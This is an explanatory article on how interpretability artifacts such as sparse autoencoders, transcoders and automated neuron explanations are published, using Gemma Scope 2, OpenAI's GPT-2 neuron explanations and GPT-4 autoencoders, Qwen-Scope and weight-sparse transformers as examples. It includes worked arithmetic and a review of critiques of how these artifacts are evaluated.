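# How interpretability artifacts are published without a lab–nonprofit partnership

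## What is published, and by whom

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its reusable products, called interpretability artifacts, are trained weights, datasets of explanations, code, and hosted services that run experiments on a model. Outside researchers rely on these artifacts partly because making them takes a lot of computing time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), estimates that training one set of tools for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip. AI companies, startups, academic projects and open research groups all publish artifacts, sometimes with a nonprofit partner and sometimes without.

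### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, carries one such list, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Each layer also contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which maps the residual stream onto a larger set of units called neurons, passes each one through a simple nonlinear function, and combines the results.

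Few neurons in language models stand for just one thing. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. They call this superposition.

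"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates superposition with tiny networks trained to compress five made-up properties of an input, some more important than others, into two numbers. When every property was always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Because the properties overlap, one active property looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare properties seldom occur together, though, so the network can filter out most of this noise.

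On the superposition account, a neuron has several unrelated meanings because several stored properties share it. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a concept lies across many neurons, the thing to look for is a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for the search. It is a small separate network, and researchers train it on activations recorded from the model until it can rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, which ideally matches one recognisable concept. Some papers call it a latent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,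 work done at OpenAI, used a version with two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the activation and b_pre is an offset. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves z, a list of feature strengths with few non-zero entries. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂.

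A toy case with four numbers and six features shows the arithmetic. Let x = (5, 4, 3, 5) and b_pre = (1, 0, 0, 1), so x − b_pre = (4, 4, 3, 4). Features 1 to 4 each point along a single number: feature 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), feature 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Feature 5 is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and feature 6 is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder's rows are these same six directions, which is how Gao and colleagues start training. The six scores are then 4, 4, 3, 4, 5.6 and 5. With k = 2, only the two highest scores are kept, so z = (0, 0, 0, 0, 5.6, 5). The decoder adds 5.6 times feature 5 to 5 times feature 6, which gives (3.36, 4.48, 3, 4). Adding b_pre back gives x̂ = (4.36, 4.48, 3, 5), which matches x in the last two numbers and is slightly off in the first two, with a squared error of 0.64.

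Six features cannot fit into four numbers unless some features share a number. The second number rises when either feature 2 or feature 5 is present, so you can't tell from that number alone which one it is. The scores of 3 and 4 for the first four features are spillover from features 5 and 6, and TopK removes them.

The size of the dictionary is called its width, which is six in the toy case and 16 million in the autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. With TopK, L0 is k. Other designs give each feature its own threshold, so the number of active features varies widely between tokens. Features that never activate are called dead. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without precautions, while 7% were dead in their largest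 autoencoder, which they trained with two changes to the method. A user can therefore learn little from width alone about how much of the dictionary works.

The reconstruction also loses some information. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with reconstructed activations in place of the real ones, its predictions were only as good as they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. This loss matters for interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's activations during a run. One such intervention, steering, strengthens or weakens a feature to change what the model writes. To raise feature 6 from 5 to 10 in the toy case, an experimenter adds 5 × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0, 3, 4) to the original x and gets (5, 4, 6, 9). The error of 0.64 does not change. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah,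 Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain that this is better than inserting an edited reconstruction, because the experimenter would then measure the effect of the edit and the damage from the reconstruction together.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse dictionary to predict the output of an MLP from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation. If experimenters hold attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) fixed, the direct links between transcoder features in different layers become linear, so they can add up how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. The 3,844 chip-hours for Gemma 2 9B were for a set of cross-layer transcoders.

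### What an outsider needs

Published weights are of little use alone. To reuse an autoencoder fully, an outsider needs:

- the base model, because the features are directions in the activations of that model;
- the artifact's weights, with a note of the layer they belong to;
- the training code;
- the training text, or text much like it;
- labels that describe what the features respond to;
- a licence that permits the intended use;
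- enough computing power to run the model and the artifact together.

Steering a model doesn't require the autoencoder's training code and text, but checking how the autoencoder was trained does. Computing hardware is often the first obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes of memory before any experiment begins.

Labeling the features also takes work, because a trained autoencoder identifies them only by number. The usual method is to show a language model passages that activate a feature and passages that do not, and have it propose a description. A language model can also test the description by using it to sort a shuffled set of passages into those two groups. Labeling a dictionary of a million features means paying to repeat this process a million times.

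### Gemma Scope 2 as a joint release

Some model developers publish artifacts in a joint release, in which an outside nonprofit takes on an agreed part of the publication. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. Its partner was Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models.

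Google DeepMind trained the collection, which covers every layer of ten models: five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and a chat version. The company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives the equations and training settings. The team released the weights under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them with credit. The training text is harder to obtain. For the pretrained models, it came from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, which Google has not published. For the chat versions, the team took user prompts from two open datasets and had the Gemma models write the replies.

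Neuronpedia supplied much of what makes the weights usable by people who did not train them. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes pages for more than 64 million features, which visitors can browse and search. Each page shows the passages that activate the feature most and the output tokens it promotes, and visitors can try out their own text. They can also steer the model on Neuronpedia's machines, so a student with a laptop can run a small experiment.

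Google's instructions also rely on the partner's tools. The download page for one of the chat models, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, shows how to load the weights with SAELens, a code library from the organisation that runs Neuronpedia, and directs readers to Neuronpedia to see what features each width contains. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post for researchers, the Google DeepMind team advises most people who want to find or steer features to choose a width of about 262,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60. For tracing computations through a large model, the team suggests transcoders with a width of 16,000, because the resources needed grow quickly.

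The arrangement has weak points. On 28 January 2026, almost six weeks after the launch, Neuronpedia was still uploading feature pages and labels for some of the models. It also depends on donations, which Decode, the project behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, raises through a host organisation called Ashgro. Johnny Lin, who created the site, released its code and more than four terabytes of its data in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). This is a partial safeguard, because others could run a copy if the original closed.

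Neuronpedia's catalogue also lists autoencoders from OpenAI, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Alibaba. A release counts as joint if the nonprofit took part in publishing it. A listing alone is not enough, since the site can add an artifact long after its makers have published it.

### Four channels without such a partner

In a lab-direct release, the company that developed the model or the method publishes alone. OpenAI did this with its explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and Alibaba with Qwen-Scope, its autoencoders for the Qwen models. The developer has the model, the training text and the chips. Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, could have trained an autoencoder on GPT-4. The developer also decides how much to release. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, but the public could see the GPT-4 autoencoder only through an online viewer. Outsiders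 can still build on a direct release. In 2023, Lin used OpenAI's data and code to build the first version of Neuronpedia as a reference site for GPT-2 small's neurons.

A startup can pay for engineers and chips with investors' money, but it also needs customers. Goodfire published autoencoders for Meta's Llama models and built Ember, a hosted service for working with a model's features. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, from Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others, partly to develop Ember "in partnership with customers". Funding on that scale can give researchers access to large models they could never host themselves, but it also ties a research tool to a company's business plan.

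Shared academic infrastructure gives researchers access to models, but they must bring or find the features themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on shared computers. Researchers send it experiments written with its code library, NNsight, which is also used outside NDIF. Chanin and colleagues report that by January 2026 Neuronpedia was running several models on NNsight, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

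An open research group can publish everything from the training text to the finished model. EleutherAI did this with Pythia, a family of language models released with their training data and checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The group has also released autoencoders for other developers' models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Open research groups come closer than any other channel to providing all that an outsider needs, although the Pythia models are small and old by current standards.

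The people in these channels know each other and often work together. In August 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly wrote an overview of research on tracing computations (announced in Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Anthropic also gives money to both Neuronpedia and Goodfire. The channels differ less in who takes part than in what outsiders receive, and three questions help distinguish them.

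An outsider who follows the published code and text may not get the same artifact. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders with the same design and data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features.

Publishers tend to trade reach against duration. A downloaded file works for as long as somebody keeps a copy and a machine that can run it, but users need their own machine. A hosted service can give users access to a much larger model, but only until the operator switches it off.

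Even the publishers have doubts about how useful these artifacts are. In the post that introduced Gemma Scope 2 to researchers, the Google DeepMind team said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped others would find them useful. Usefulness depends largely on the purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a sentiment feature, which may predict the sentiment of a text, steer the sentiment of what the model writes, or be part of how the model reaches a judgement. Each of these claims needs its own test, and a feature that works well for steering can still be a poor guide to what the model does when nobody intervenes.

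## OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 neurons

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI published a short written explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest of its GPT-2 models from 2019. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, wrote the explanations and helped grade them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. This was the first large example of a lab-direct release, in which no outside organisation takes part in publishing the results. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

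Until then, people mostly worked out what a neuron responds to by reading the text that activated it. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 51,000 hours to do this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI presented the release as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The company expected explanations to improve as the models writing them improved.

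### Explaining, simulating and scoring

To get data for its explanations, the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023).

In the first step, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts that activated a neuron most, laid out as a list of tokens with the activation next to each. It writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". In the second step, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The third step compares these predictions with the real activations by computing their correlation:

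r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

A hypothetical neuron might activate on "2000" but not on "2001", and GPT-4 might explain it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The test text is "She moved here in 2000."

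| Token | She | moved | here | in | 2000 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the predicted ones average 1. Subtracting these averages gives (−2, −2, −2, −2, 8, 0) and (−1, −1, −1, −1, 5, −1). The products of the paired values sum to 48, and the squares in each list sum to 80 and 30. The score is therefore 48 / √(80 × 30), or about 0.98. Predicting 6 instead of 10 doesn't itself lower the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not their scale.

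The test could also include a second text, "She moved here in 2001." The neuron stays at zero throughout this text, but the explanation leads GPT-4 to predict 6 on "2001", so the score over all twelve tokens falls to 48 / √(92 × 60), or 0.65. The explanation is the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on which text is used.

The published scores are mostly based on ten excerpts per neuron: five that activate it strongly and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, that the team didn't use random text alone because neurons activate so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. They add that a neuron may have several unrelated meanings, and including its strongest activations makes a short explanation more likely to match at least one of them.

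Bills and colleagues also devised a more direct test, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measures how much the model's output changes. It then compares this with the change from holding the neuron at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

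In ablation scoring, an explanation scores 1 if substituting the predicted activations leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. This takes a lot of computing, so the team mostly used correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, because one run of GPT-4 might have written explanations that another run could use but that meant little to a human reader.

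### What was free and what was not

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400 neurons each), along with a website for viewing neurons and the code for generating and scoring explanations. Outsiders could also access the activation records. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, reused the records for 12,800 neurons in the first two layers to study whether the tokens that activate a neuron most have similar meanings.

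The published explanations were free to read, but generating new ones cost money because OpenAI's code sent requests to the company's models through its paid API. Lee and colleagues found that the original prompt averaged 2,338 tokens per neuron, including the worked examples that showed GPT-4 what to do. At that rate, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL again would take about 718 million tokens, not counting scoring.

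Outsiders also could not repeat OpenAI's scoring exactly, even though they could download GPT-2 XL, the explanations and the code. The scoring procedure needed the probabilities that the simulating model assigns to possible tokens, and OpenAI's API did not return these for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, instead.

They improved the method, which is a good argument for releasing the code. Their simplest prompt showed GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 the plain text, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and needed only 959 tokens per neuron. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 there was no clear difference in quality, so the main benefit was using fewer tokens.

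### Most explanations scored poorly

The average score was about 0.15, as Pichat and colleagues report. OpenAI said in its announcement that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and described the dataset as imperfect. By OpenAI's count, just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A later count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones.

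Some of the neurons the team picked out by hand show what it hoped to find. One activates on "had" when the sentence describes how things might have gone differently. Another activates where a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Neither is easy to find by searching for particular words.

Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores dropped sharply when the team applied the method to larger models. The drop was awkward for a project that aimed to eventually interpret OpenAI's largest models. Scores improved only slowly as the explaining model got stronger.

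The team also hired contractors to write explanations for comparison. GPT-4's explanations were worse than the contractors', but the contractors' scored low too, so better writing alone would not have fixed the low scores. One possible cause is the simulator, which was also worse than people at predicting activations. Another is that many neurons have no short description.

An experiment by Bills and colleagues supports the second explanation. The team searched for directions, or combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched those predicted from the explanation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain is expected because the search was designed to raise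 the score, but the result still fits the superposition account, in which a single neuron is often the wrong thing to explain.

Even moderately good published scores could be hard to reproduce. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 and the original prompt to re-explain neurons with published scores above 0.35, the new explanations scored 0.23 on average. They used a weaker simulator, which probably accounts for part of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to chance, because selecting neurons with high scores favors those that happened to score well the first time.

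### Testing the best explanations

Four months after the release, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. If the dataset contained reliable explanations, they should have been among those with high scores.

Their first test, which they call the observational mode, treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To check the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one. To check the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fit the explanation. They also checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

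On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation (the precision), but only 50% of the text that activated it fit the explanation (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Random pairs of neurons and explanations scored 0.00, so the explanations contained information about their neurons. OpenAI's published scores did not help identify the better explanations, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 neurons had published scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect.

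Some of the errors were systematic. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on days without "on" before them. It seems to have been responding to a grammatical pattern common with days of the week. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on big and major ones. Most of the unexplained activations had no clear connection with the label.

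An explanation with these faults can score above 0.8 because the excerpts used for scoring may not expose them. Huang and colleagues give the case of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has an explanation naming both 2000 and 2001, like the invented one above. GPT-4 predicts the activations well in the five excerpts where they are strongest, since those contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never comes up.

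Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by deliberately making the labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. Plain correlation passed this test, but it failed when computed on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, as OpenAI had done. The problem with OpenAI's score was therefore the choice of text rather than the formula.

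The observational test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that its best explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activations, and an explanation can do that while missing many weaker ones. But a user who sees the label "days of the week" is unlikely to assume that it describes only the strongest activations.

### Swapping activations

The second test, the intervention mode, checks whether the model uses a neuron in the way its explanation suggests. A neuron can activate on years without affecting what the model does with them.

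Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "The year after 2023 is", which the model must complete. An experimenter runs the sentence with 2000 instead of 2023 and saves the neuron's activation, then runs the 2023 sentence with the saved value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects the output.

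Single neurons rarely have that much influence, so the team also swapped groups of neurons at once. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and time expressions, and set two tasks for each. The explanations for these concepts cover about 80,000 neurons. For numbers, the tasks were converting units and comparing two values. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well the relevant explanation had scored and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They then counted how often the output changed as expected over 256 pairs of sentences. For comparison, they swapped the same number of random neurons, and the same number of neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test sentences.

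On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing at random, though the explanations had a modest advantage on numbers. Choosing neurons by their actual activations worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

In that last comparison, some groups of neurons had large effects on the output, but the explanations did not identify them. If no group had affected the output, the fault could have been the choice of neurons as the unit of study. That choice was also a problem, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

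They also object to the wording of the explanations. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. They suggest that a programming language might be better, because it would make each explanation's predictions exact.

### What OpenAI had already conceded

OpenAI had itself listed several limitations when it published the dataset. A neuron may have many meanings, or one that people have no word for, and a short phrase cannot capture either. The explanations describe only what activates a neuron, not its effects on the output. For example, the activation of a neuron on full stops could be used to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. OpenAI also warned that, because the explanations describe correlations, even high-scoring ones might do badly on text unlike the test text.

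These limits weaken part of the criticism. The swapping experiment tests a causal claim that OpenAI did not make, and the sentences in the observational test are partly the unfamiliar text that OpenAI had warned about. But researchers still can't assume the dataset's labels are correct. If they used it to find and edit the neurons for a concept, they would do about as well on most of these tasks by picking neurons at random. If they kept only explanations that scored above 0.8, the labels would still miss half of what activated the neurons. Huang and colleagues allow that the explanations can be useful for exploring hypotheses. Treating a label as a guess and testing it on new text is probably the safest use.

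### Reuse and replacement

At least one study did use the dataset as an answer key. Lee and colleagues judged some of their new explanations by how closely the wording matched OpenAI's. They knew that OpenAI's explanations were not ground truth, and mostly restricted the comparison to neurons with high scores. Given what Huang and colleagues found about high-scoring neurons, the match is better evidence that a cheaper prompt could imitate GPT-4 than that it described the neurons correctly. Lee and colleagues' simulated scores and human ratings are better evidence that the descriptions were correct.

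Later researchers have used the method more than the data. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists nine later studies that score descriptions by simulating activations. Feldhus and Kopf see a weakness in relying on one opaque model to grade explanations of another, since a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns. The newer studies they survey mostly describe neurons or SAE features in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Pythia rather than GPT-2 XL, although some still include GPT-2 models.

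*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from EleutherAI, adapted the approach to dictionaries far larger than OpenAI's set of neurons. OpenAI also moved on to autoencoders but had the same problem as before, writing in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models to explain features, using automatically written descriptions as the training answers. Errors in those descriptions could carry over into the trained models.

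By December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht were describing the OpenAI interpretability team as "departed but not forgotten". People outside OpenAI have kept using the team's code. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page offers a version of the team's explanation method that Lin modified to work with newer models and longer text. In 2026, Neuronpedia still showed an explanation that GPT-4 Turbo had written with this method for a neuron in GPT-2 small. The explanation begins "partial or full words with a value of 1 or higher", which seems to describe the activation numbers in the prompt more than anything in the text. The page gives no score for the explanation, but has a button for generating a new one with Claude Haiku 4.5.

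## Autoencoders published by model developers: OpenAI and Qwen

OpenAI moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders in June 2024. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a much larger collection of autoencoders for its own models. Neither developer had an outside partner in the release. The best argument for publishing without one is that a developer has training text, computing power and knowledge of the model that outsiders lack.

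An autoencoder can only learn features that appear in its training text. Alibaba Cloud gave this as a reason for sampling half a billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data, which it said would ensure "broad feature coverage". The need for computing power is clearest at OpenAI, which trained its largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. The autoencoder was so big that the team split it 512 ways across its chips.

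OpenAI also had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on each of them, a comparison nobody outside the company could have run, and found that a larger model needs a larger autoencoder to reach the same reconstruction error.

Both developers said they wanted outsiders to build on the work. OpenAI hoped its paper would make it easier for others to train large autoencoders. It also hoped the features would help monitor and steer language models in the short term, and planned to test this on its own leading models. The Qwen team had already used its features to fix faults in models during training.

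### OpenAI's recipe

Most earlier autoencoders kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The penalty removes weak features, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Suppose a feature needs a strength of 5 to rebuild an activation exactly. At strength z the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the strength is 4 instead of 5, so the rebuilt activation is too weak. Researchers also need trial and error to find the λ that gives the L0 they want.

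The TopK rule avoids both problems, because k sets L0 directly and the loss needs no penalty. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had described the rule in 2013, and OpenAI made it work at scale on language models. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the same features active and searched for better strengths. The best strengths were higher on average than the original ones in the older autoencoders, but not in the TopK autoencoders.

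A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k features, whether the token is simple or complicated. An autoencoder can also overfit to its k. When the team increased the number of active features after training, reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became much worse.

Dead features needed a separate fix. A feature that never reaches the top k has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training gives it no reason to change. The team added an auxiliary loss that sets dead features to work on the error e = x − x̂, which is whatever the live features failed to rebuild:

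total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction of e from the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512 of them. In the toy case with four numbers and six features, the autoencoder rebuilt (5, 4, 3, 5) as (4.36, 4.48, 3, 5), so e = (0.64, −0.48, 0, 0). Suppose feature 1, which points along (1, 0, 0, 0), is dead. Its score of 4 gives ê = (4, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between e and ê is 3.36² + 0.48² = 11.52, and the total loss is 0.64 + 11.52/32 = 1.

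Training can reduce this loss by lowering the score and turning feature 1 towards (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), the direction of the error. Over many activations, a dead feature moves towards something the live features often miss, until it scores high enough on some text to enter the top k. The auxiliary loss increases compute by about 10%. Most of the fall in dead features comes from this loss and from starting the encoder and decoder in matching directions.

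### What more features buy

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. They scaled the error so that always guessing the average activation would score 1. For n features, of which k are active, the formula is:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, this comes to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. A dictionary of 131,072 features would have an error of 0.42, and one of 16.8 million would have 0.30. Making the dictionary 128 times larger therefore roughly halves the part of the error that depends on size but leaves the constant 0.20 unchanged. Gao and colleagues suggest that this constant error may come from noise, or from structure in the activations that a sparse dictionary cannot represent.

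OpenAI suggested that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. If the formula held that far, a trillion features at k = 32 would still leave an error of 0.22. Increasing k lowers the minimum error only slowly.

The 16-million-feature autoencoder covers a single point in GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through its layers, and was trained only on 64-token passages. Even OpenAI lacked the computing power to train it until it stopped improving. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the team preferred the comparison with a model trained on a tenth of the computing power.

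### Download GPT-2, look at GPT-4

Outsiders can repeat some of the paper's experiments with OpenAI's code and the GPT-2 small autoencoders. In one, the team found a profanity feature in a GPT-2 dictionary of 131,072 features, and the model swore much less when they forced that feature to negative values. Neuronpedia now also hosts the GPT-2 autoencoders, so people can search them without downloading anything.

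The GPT-4 viewer shows only passages that activate a feature. One feature, for example, activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. A visitor can read the passages and judge whether they have something in common, but cannot enter a new sentence, steer the model or measure the reconstruction error.

Reading the passages that activate a feature is a weak test of its label, as it was for OpenAI's neurons. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every passage but is too broad, which becomes clear only when someone tries sentences with other uses of "stop" and the feature does not activate. Anyone can run that test on GPT-2 small, but only OpenAI could run it on GPT-4.

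The GPT-4 features were also the ones that most needed checking. The team thought most features in its GPT-2 small autoencoders were interpretable, even on randomly chosen activations, but said that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. A service that accepted new text would have let outsiders test the GPT-4 features without access to any weights.

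### Models that are easier to take apart

OpenAI's next large release of this kind, in November 2025, was a set of small language models designed to be easier to understand. Researchers use autoencoders to separate concepts that are mixed together in a trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this mixing during training by setting almost all the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections and could not easily spread a concept across many others.

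The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quote mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

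The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The team therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes with the closing brackets. The complete model did make those mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

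These results come from three circuits that the team chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to work out. The models are also very inefficient to train, and the team doubts that they will ever match leading models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and proposes extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models as one way to avoid this inefficiency.

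This time OpenAI released the models themselves. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the download, lists:

- a model with 118 million parameters, which contains the string-closing circuit;
- a model with 475 million parameters, which contains the circuits for nested lists and for tracking the type of a variable;
- the models of different sizes and sparsity that the team used to study scaling;
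- two "bridge" models, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and an ordinary one;
- three ordinary models for comparison.

The release also includes the circuits, code for running the models and an interactive viewer. OpenAI offers the 475-million-parameter model separately, as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits changes and commercial use.

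In January 2026 the guide still had the word "todo" in place of the exact training settings, which an outsider would need to repeat the work. According to the guide, OpenAI trained the 118-million-parameter model with slightly different methods from those in the paper.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, wrote a new version of the code, adding the circuit-finding algorithm and the bridge training. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes the results. The researcher trained new sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in an ordinary model on two of three tasks. The result on the third task was weaker.

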